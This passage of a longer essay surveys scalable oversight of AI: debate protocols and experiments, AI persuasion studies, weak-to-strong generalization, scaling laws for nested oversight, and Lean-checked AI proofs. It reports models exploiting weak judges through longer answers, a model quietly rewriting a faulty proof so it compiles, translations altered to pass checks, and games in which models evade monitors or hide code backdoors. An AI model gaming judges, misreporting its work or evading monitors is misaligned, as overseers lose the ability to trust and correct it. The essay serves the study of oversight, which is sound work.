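An overseer might not mind this if knowing what a representation does were enough. Suppose researchers find a pattern in a company's AI that makes it ask permission before deleting files. The AI asks more often when they strengthen the pattern, and deletes files without asking when they remove it. The researchers can't say what the pattern represents, but they can watch for it and block deletions when it is absent.

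This works as long as the pattern keeps having the same effect. The pattern might represent "nobody can undo this" or "somebody is checking". If people watched every deletion during testing, the results would fit either reading. But when the AI works alone at night, it would still ask about an irreversible deletion only under the first reading. The researchers could tell the two apart by testing the AI when it believes that nobody is watching, but they would have to think of that difference first. If the pattern represents something for which people have no concept, they may never think of the test they need.

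They could vary the circumstances at random and record when the pattern appears. After enough trials they might be able to predict it, and would then have partly learned the concept, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's. Until then, the company can rely on the pattern only in conditions like those it has tested, and should have the AI stop and wait for a person in any others.

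## Weaker judges and stronger debaters

An overseer who cannot understand a system's concepts could still use an equally capable system to find mistakes in its answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a less capable human judge decides which one won. The debate is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

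### One path through the argument

In their example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debate ends when neither can add anything that could change the judge's mind.

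The judge never hears most of the possible arguments about Alaska and Bali. But if both debaters are good enough, each has used the best one available, so one short exchange is evidence about the whole tree of arguments. Similarly, an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is probably better by watching them play and counting the score, without understanding the moves. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and his co-authors say that only experiments can show where this is true.

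They also gave a mathematical argument for why debate could be powerful. Suppose the judge can make only quick checks. Alone, the judge can answer questions in the class P, which a computer can solve quickly. With one adviser, the judge can also settle questions in NP, whose answers are quick to check once someone has found them. With two debaters who take turns, the judge can settle questions of the form

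∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …).

Here *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's check. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the check favours her. If longer questions can have more turns, these formulas cover all of PSPACE, as interactive proofs do. Debate relies on an opponent who can find a lie, while interactive proofs use random questions to catch it.

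For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. The rules require her to split the total, so she claims 95 below 500 and 75 above. Bob points to the upper half, where the true number is 73. They keep halving the range, and after about ten rounds only one number is left. A range of a trillion would take about 40 rounds. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check whether the last number is prime.

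The theorem assumes optimal play, so Bob always knows which half contains the lie, no matter how much calculation that takes. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In a small experiment, they had two programs debate which handwritten digit an image showed, with a judge who saw only the pixels the programs revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

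### Flaws that nobody can find

Optimal play is a strong assumption because a debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but finding factors this large is impractical. Alice divides the range in which the smaller factor must lie into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which. If he picks one at random and they keep repeating this step, the debate will almost certainly end at a true statement, and Alice will win.

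Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes described it in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that an honest side can win with moderate computation, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people could judge. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works.

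Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice go on dividing her argument and changed Bob's task. He only has to say how likely each claim is:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns points if her answer fits his estimate.
2. Alice breaks her case into a few smaller claims, and Bob gives each a probability.
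3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns points in proportion to his error, and if she is wrong, she loses them.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until a claim is small enough for a person to check.

In the example, Bob gives each of the ten parts a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice bets that this is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average she gains nothing. She gains nothing from her opening answer either, because Bob has run the fast test and knows that the number isn't prime.

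The main theorem is that Bob can keep any dishonest Alice's average payoff close to zero, using computation comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win if she can answer every claim that her argument breaks down into and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a small number.

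Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels of evidence this robust, that is 1/256. If an argument instead has a million steps that all have to hold, and Alice keeps halving it, ρ is 2 and there are about 20 levels. Her guaranteed reward is then only about 1/2,000,000, which is too small to have much effect on training.

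If Alice has no stable argument for a true answer, she loses, so people miss the true answer but don't accept a false one. The protocol also works only if Alice makes few claims per round, since each additional claim multiplies the bound on Bob's effort by about eight. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three co-authors found and corrected the error.

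### Debates in front of real judges

These theorems describe what debaters could do after ideal training. Most experiments have instead had a weaker model judge debates between existing language models. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for a randomly assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. On all nine tasks, each with 128 questions, judges were right more often after debate than after consultancy.

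Consultancy is easy to beat, however, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues compared debate with having the judge answer alone, debate was clearly better only on reading tasks where the debaters had seen an article and the judge hadn't. In mathematics, logic and science, it helped little or not at all. The researchers also let the consultant choose its own side, and found that judges believed it just as readily when it had chosen wrongly. Judges caught more of these wrong choices in debates.

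In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technical subjects outside their expertise. About half started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. They chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

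The percentages for debate are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. This is fairly good evidence that debate corrects false beliefs, but with so few judges, the final score could still be the result of guessing, which would give 50%. Groups whose votes were weighted by confidence reached 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not help.

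Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the fall was not statistically significant. Both already knew most of the answers, so this is a poor test of how an AI judge would do with questions that are too hard for it.

### Truth and skill

The judge may also follow the debater who argues better. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, an AI rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, by adding padding, jargon or logical fallacies, or by anchoring the reader to an early piece of information. The researchers then asked 369 people who was guilty. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not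 that side was accusing the real culprit.

This effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points, and none of the four methods had a significant effect by itself. The researchers also kept only rewritten speeches that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary padding or jargon would probably have a smaller effect. But training against human judges would select for persuasive speeches in much the same way.

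AI systems already persuade people better than human experts do, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and each did about eight hours of paid research. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

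Most of the advantage seems to come from the volume of text AI produces. AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In earlier experiments reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the amount of factual detail also mattered more than model size or how well the model tailored its message to the listener.

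These conversations don't show whether people moved towards the truth, since policy questions rarely have a known right answer. They also had only one persuader. In a debate, two equally skilled systems would argue opposing sides, and their skill should cancel out unless the false side is easier to argue or one side finds a weakness in the judge.

One side did find such a weakness when Google DeepMind trained models by debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had Alice solve mathematics problems and Bob criticise her solutions. Both were the same model in different roles, and a weaker model, kept fixed during training, decided who won. In early runs, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers then limited him to 150 words.

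With the word limit, debate worked better than training without a critic. Without a critic, Alice learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob as the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Kenton and his colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. The word limit did prevent this, but it also makes subtle objections harder to explain, and an objection that uses a concept new to the judge would take more words than most.

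### Students that know more than their teachers

A supervisor's mistakes do less damage if the system doesn't learn to repeat them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this with a weak model in place of human supervisors. The weak model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and a strong model trains on the labels. The researchers hope the strong model already knows how to do the task, so that it can learn from the labels which task is meant and ignore their mistakes.

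They list properties that a good result should have. The strong model should disagree with its teacher when the teacher is wrong, its answers should be consistent, and the concept should be natural enough to the model that training doesn't have to change the model much. These resemble the properties the Alignment Research Center wanted in an honest reporter for the vault. Like that reporter, the strong model could learn to simulate its teacher instead of learning the concept.

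*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, sets limits on the method by giving bounds on the student's errors that depend on the teacher. The teacher has to do well on new examples and be calibrated, so that when it is 80% sure, for example, it is right about 80% of the time. Training also has to stop before the student starts to copy the teacher's mistakes.

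How much a teacher's mistakes mislead the student depends on whether they are random or consistent. A strong student can average out the errors if the teacher mislabels one photograph in five at random, but if the teacher labels every husky a wolf, the student may learn to do the same. People who lack a concept would tend to make consistent errors, as the physician of 1600 did when he blamed every case of malaria on bad air.

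### Concepts the judge lacks

The judge of a debate needs few concepts in common with the debaters if the argument ends in something they can all observe, such as the result of a game or a check of whether one number is prime. Other arguments don't end this way. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether the diamond in the vault is real, and Bob knows that Alice's plan tampers with the camera using a property of transistors that nobody has discovered. If he can suggest an experiment that would reveal the tampering, the judge can run it. Otherwise he has to teach the judge some new physics while Alice disputes every step. The judge then has to decide who sounds right, and may choose the more skilled debater over the truthful one.

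The prover-estimator theorem includes this requirement in its definitions, since every argument must break down into claims on which human judgment is the final authority. Burns et al. also assume shared concepts, because their approach needs the strong model to represent the task in a way that the teacher's labels can pick out. The teacher need not be able to explain those concepts.

The experiments barely test any of this. The judges lacked access to an article, knowledge of a subject or skill at mathematics, but researchers chose all the questions and stated them in human terms. For example, a judge might not know whether supersonic airliners ever flew, but would know what an airliner is. In a better test, two copies of a strong chess program could debate a move in words, without playing it out, before judges who play chess but have never learned the concept behind the move. Researchers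 could then play out the position to check the judges' decisions.

### Wider gaps and longer chains

If judge and debater are too far apart, developers could put other systems between them. People would oversee a slightly stronger AI, which would oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well this would work, using Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If the overseer has a rating of *E*₁ and the overseen system a rating of *E*₂, the overseer's chance of winning is

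*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. If the overseer is 400 points behind, the chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

The researchers had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight. They rated each model separately in each role and compared those ratings with its general ability, taken from a ranking based on users' votes. A 400-point gap in general ability can correspond to a larger or smaller gap in a particular game. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds at that 400-point gap, using the best number of intermediate overseers.

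| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success at a 400-point gap | Who gains more from general ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% | Overseen system |
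| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | Overseer |

Debate seems to do best, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing, so debate adds almost nothing at this gap. The other figures also need careful interpretation. In the backdoor game, stronger models were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding faults from the reviewer. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. All the models date from early 2025 or before and were instructed to evade oversight.

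Engels and his co-authors assume that a chain works only if every step succeeds, so they multiply the steps' chances of success. Dividing the gap into shorter steps makes each one easier but requires more of them. The next table applies their formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that both sides gain equally from general ability. In the last column, the task favours the overseer by 400 points, so an overseer would win 91% of the time against an opponent of equal general ability.

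| Number of steps | The task favours neither side | The task favours the overseer by 400 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

A chain of overseers helps only if the task is easier for the overseers than for the systems they oversee, and even then the chain can be too long. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when the task favours neither side. They also consider the case where people have to repeat the whole process regularly and one failure is permanent. With a 1% risk of failure each time, the chance of avoiding failure drops to about half after 69 repetitions.

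Neighbours in such a chain would probably share most of their concepts, so each step would need less translation than a direct link between people and the strongest system. But small losses can add up. In the bent coin example, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allowed up to 0.12 bits of uncertainty per translation, so ten in a row with the same limit could leave up to 1.2 bits. A yes-or-no answer contains at most 1 bit, so the theorem would no longer guarantee that any of the meaning survived, though the real loss could be much smaller.

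People at the bottom of the chain could do without the concepts and ask only for a verdict, such as "this plan is safe". They would then depend on every overseer to use "safe" the way they do. They could check this where the verdicts have observable consequences. Elsewhere, they would be like Davidson's listener, who hears about Plutonian only from a Saturnian.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps fail independently. If every overseer learned from the same kind of human labels, they could all have learned to say what people would believe, and each would approve of the next. Carro and her colleagues found a related problem among AI judges that discussed their verdicts in groups of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs 8.6% of the time. In groups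 of mixed models, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 11.1% of the time, and those in an incorrect minority corrected theirs 27.8% of the time.

Developers could therefore build the chain from different companies' models. But those models learn from much of the same text, so they could still share a mistake, and then none of the overseers would report it.

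## Machine proofs that people can check but not follow

Judges of a debate can share a mistake or be swayed by the better speaker. Mathematicians can use a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It makes no judgments, so persuasion has no effect on it. The AI proofs of 2026 mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013.

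### Checking without insight

Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so 2 is S(S(0)). Addition has two rules: *n* + 0 = *n*, and *n* + S(*m*) = S(*n* + *m*). A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then takes three steps:

1. 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1), by the second rule, because 2 is S(1).
2. 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0), by the second rule again, so 2 + 2 = S(S(2 + 0)).
3. 2 + 0 = 2, by the first rule, so 2 + 2 = S(S(2)), which is 4.

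A program can check a formal proof by comparing each line with the rules, which requires no understanding of what numbers are for. A research proof may have millions of such steps, and its author can find them by any method, including guesswork. A small program called the kernel checks the proof. Experts can read the whole kernel, and several people have written independent versions that can recheck the same proof.

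The proof may also use concepts that only its author understands. An author can define any new object as long as the definition reduces to things Lean already has, and the kernel checks unfamiliar definitions the same way as familiar ones. An AI with an alien ontology could therefore prove a theorem to people who never learned its concepts, provided it stated the theorem itself in concepts they understood.

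A proof can pass Lean's check and still have a gap. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing step or add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof, so careful readers search for both. When OpenAI released Lean proofs for ten long-standing problems in August 2026, Quartz reported that they contained no "sorry".

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians argued about proofs they couldn't follow long before AI produced any. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to confirm that no smallest counterexample could contain any of them. No person could repeat that calculation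 by hand, and Appel and Haken had to correct errors that readers found in the long part of the proof written by people.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a version of the proof in Coq, another proof assistant. It covered both the argument and the calculation, so mathematicians no longer had to trust programs written specially for this problem, but it did not give them a simpler reason why four colours are enough.

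Gonthier also had to define "neighbouring" in Coq. Mapmakers count regions as neighbours only if they share a stretch of border, and he had to make that rule explicit. If touching at a point were enough, five slices of a pie that meet at the centre would need five colours, and the theorem would be false.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

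*An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI said that some of the others could contain errors and promised corrections. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 more. Lean's kernel would reject a sign error in a formal proof, since a line with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the line before it.

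Mathematicians have been slow to endorse the collection. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI had confirmed the results. But according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group said that its involvement was not a validation. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If that paper has a Lean proof, mathematicians can rely on the result while they wait for a better explanation, but otherwise they have only the unreadable text.

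### Navier–Stokes

The best-known case is the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a blowup can happen. Up to 10,000 AI agents worked on it for about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The fluid in the proof starts at rest and a smooth outside force drives it, which Clay's rules allow.

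Mathematicians generally believe the result because Lean accepted the formal proof, but they have learned little from the 166-page paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper. Researchers had hoped that a solution would bring new tools for studying turbulence, but knowing that the theorem is true doesn't provide them.

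Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* gives the later history. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed a blowup with no outside force. They had not yet released a file of numerical data that a key step relies on, so nobody could fully check their claim.

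### Two different proofs

A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this by giving GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a faulty proof of a true statement. The statement was that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The faulty proof factorised *p* as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This can't be right, because at *x* = 0 it gives −1, whereas *p*(0) is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). If the only test is whether Lean accepts the code, a system passes by repairing or replacing the argument, and a reader who sees the code compile may conclude that the original was sound.

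They then found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of one function to control the first *m* derivatives of another. The closest Lean version needs *m* + 5, so it proves less. For a bound on the effect of pressure, the code proves a different result by a different argument.

Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So the main theorem probably holds. But a mathematician who borrowed the lemma from the paper would be relying on a claim that the Lean code doesn't establish. People learn from the paper, which nobody has checked mechanically.

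### When 2 − 3 is 0

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0 rather than −1. Division also has to give an answer for every input, and by convention any number divided by zero is 0. Neither convention leads to a contradiction, because Lean's theorems include the conditions they need. For instance, (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* holds for natural numbers only if *b* is no larger than *a*.

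Suppose a bank asks an AI to prove that customers can't overdraw their accounts. The AI represents pounds as natural numbers and proves that, for every balance *b* and withdrawal *w*,

*b* − *w* ≥ 0.

This is true, and the proof takes one line because no natural number is below 0. But a customer with £2 can now withdraw £3. The account shows 0 and the bank has lost £1. If the AI had used integers, which include negative numbers, 2 − 3 would be −1 and the statement would be false. Lean would then accept a proof only with the extra condition that *w* is at most *b*, and the bank would know that its software has to enforce this.

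Division can cause the same trouble. A manufacturer wants a proof that a valve's failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of tests, is below 1%. If nobody has tested the valve, the rate is 0/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, so the claim counts as true.

A person who knows these conventions would catch both mistakes quickly. Mistakes are harder to catch when the statement uses definitions that depend on further definitions, because an error in any of them can change what the theorem means. The overseer doesn't have to read the whole proof, but she has to understand everything the statement depends on.

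In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is one half of another Clay problem. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. They could still check the code against the problem because people invented Yang–Mills theory, so the statement uses concepts that physicists know well.

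Alpöge's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude is more extreme. The hypothesis concerns how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. He released 17 million lines of Lean code on 20 November, and said he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out. According to Hindustan Times, the organisation that develops Lean and another that supports its shared library certified the next day that the statement and the proof were correct. A slightly later Hindustan Times article, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, says that nobody outside the team had reported checking the statement, which is hard to reconcile with the certificate.

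In both cases, people stated the problem long before any AI worked on it. If an AI stated a theorem about objects it had invented, the kernel could check the proof just as well, but people might not understand what the theorem meant.

### Checking the translation

AI systems increasingly write the formal statements too. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often these statements match the meaning of the originals. They had eight systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

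Their own system, which could search Lean's library and use its error messages, produced 198 translations that compiled, or 87.2% of all the statements. The two judges accepted only 131 of them, or 57.7% of all the statements. Human reviewers checked the other 67 and agreed that 54 had the wrong meaning. Lean's error messages accounted for most of the system's improvement at compiling, but nearly half of that improvement came from statements that failed the test of meaning, apparently because the system had changed what the theorem said to get it to compile.

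Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 83% of Claude Opus 5.5's, compared with 21% of those it made itself without tools. It rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that compiled, but a further review found real errors in only four of them. That review wasn't fully independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 did part of it. It also covered only rejected translations, so it couldn't find mistakes that GPT-5.2 had missed. In earlier samples from other systems, people had disagreed with 5 of 116 accepted translations.

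There isn't always a clear answer. The reviewers disagreed with each other on roughly 10% to 25% of one sample, and 18 of the 227 textbook statements were false as written or had lost some context. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) deals with this by having the judge mark each place where the original wording leaves the match undecided.

Several other methods break the comparison into parts. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a model score separately whether a formal step keeps the right objects, direction and conclusion, so that a step that proves the converse can't pass on a high average. *MechAlign* (2026) traces the definitions on which a result depends, where mistakes are easiest to miss. BEq (2025) uses Lean to try to prove that two formal statements imply each other. A version adapted by Zhang and colleagues confirmed this for 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations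 and left the others unsettled. This only shows that two formal statements agree, so somebody still has to compare at least one of them with the original.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no method can always succeed. They show that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether a program will eventually stop. No computer can do that for every program. Their result concerns the worst case, so ordinary textbook theorems may be much easier, and the newest models' scores suggest that most of these theorems are.

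### Beyond mathematics

Proof assistants can also check software, if someone can state precisely what it should do. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof assumed that the processor worked as described. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a flaw in many common processors that lets one program infer another's secrets from small differences in timing. The seL4 proof did not cover leaks of this kind.

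Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, lists the soundness of a formal proof among the things that take little effort to check. He lists whether code fulfils a specification, and whether a medical paper's findings hold up, among those that take a lot. Most software has no formal specification, and somebody would have to write one before a proof could help.

The vault's owner could ask for a proof that her diamond will stay on its pedestal. The proof would have to start from axioms about cameras, transistors and thieves. If the AI knew something about transistors that the axioms left out, the diamond could disappear even though every line of the proof was correct.

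A political plan is even harder to verify this way. Suppose an AI offers a proof that its plan will halve child poverty. The proof would need a model of how parents, employers and voters will react, and Lean could check only whether the conclusion follows from that model. The proof would also need a definition of poverty. If that is an income below 60% of the national median, the plan could meet its specification by causing a recession that lowers the median, without making any child better off.

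## Medicines, air conditioners and hired experts: using what one does not understand

People rarely ask for a proof, or even an explanation, before they use something. On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon removed a tumour from the man's neck. Surgeons in Europe were using ether within months, though nobody knew why it worked. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. Most researchers therefore believed for decades that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics block a firefly protein even when no fat is present, and most researchers now think the drugs act on proteins in nerve cells. But different anaesthetics act on different proteins, and researchers still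 don't agree on how they make a person unconscious.

Early anaesthesia sometimes killed patients. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old girl in the north of England, died within minutes of inhaling chloroform to have a toenail removed. Doctors made anaesthesia safer by measuring doses, watching patients' breathing and heartbeat, and giving up drugs that killed too many people, including chloroform. They did this by seeing what happened to patients, without a theory of unconsciousness.

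### Accuracy or explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applied this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He disagreed with people who said hospitals should prefer a system that can explain its conclusions to a more accurate one that can't, because medicine doesn't hold its own treatments to that standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. London wanted regulators to ask for rigorous tests of a system's accuracy and to restrict the system to the tasks on which it has passed.

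A plausible explanation can also lead doctors to use a treatment that kills people. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large American trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

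A medical project from the 1990s gives a reason not to use what one does not understand. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A program that learned readable rules from hospital records produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. In the records, patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A neural network made more accurate predictions, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could see.

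London's restriction helps here only if the tests cover the actual use. The network had passed a test of predicting deaths under the usual care, but the hospital wanted to use it to change that care. A trial comparing survival with and without the network could have revealed the problem, but with some harm to patients with asthma. The readable rules revealed it before anyone was hurt. Explanations are therefore useful even to someone who accepts London's argument, because they can expose a fault that would be harmful to discover by trial.

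### What a trial can establish

Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug and none is harmed. If the risk to each patient is *r*, the probability of this result is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher risk would make the result even less likely, so 1 in 1,000 is the 95% upper limit on the risk. For any large number of patients *n*, the limit is about 3/*n*. To bring it down to 1 in a million, researchers would need three million patients and no injuries.

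Halothane, an anaesthetic that doctors began using in 1956, caused fatal liver damage in roughly 1 patient in 35,000. A trial of 3,000 patients would have had about an 8% chance of including even one such case. Doctors discovered the danger because they kept recording what happened to patients after the drug was in general use.

The calculation also assumes that the trial's patients resemble later ones and that any harm appears before the trial ends. Thalidomide shows what can happen otherwise. The German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957. Mice and rats survived very large doses, so the company advertised it as exceptionally safe, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. If a woman takes it about three to five weeks after conception, it can stop the baby's limbs from growing. The drug severely injured around 10,000 children. Grünenthal withdrew it in Germany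 in November 1961.

A trial with a million men would have given no warning of this. Doctors made the connection partly because babies without arms are normally so rare. They might have taken much longer if the drug had instead slightly increased the rate of a common illness.

American regulators approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a bone marrow cancer, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy. Researchers didn't identify the main protein it binds to until 2010. By then, doctors had been using it safely for years because they knew that it injured fetuses, even though they didn't know how.

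These cases suggest four conditions under which people can safely use something they don't understand:

- They can repeat the trial many times, on cases like those they will meet later.
- A failure does limited harm, so that they survive it and can change course.
- They can see the outcome soon enough, and tell what caused it.
- The thing they are testing does not adapt to the test.

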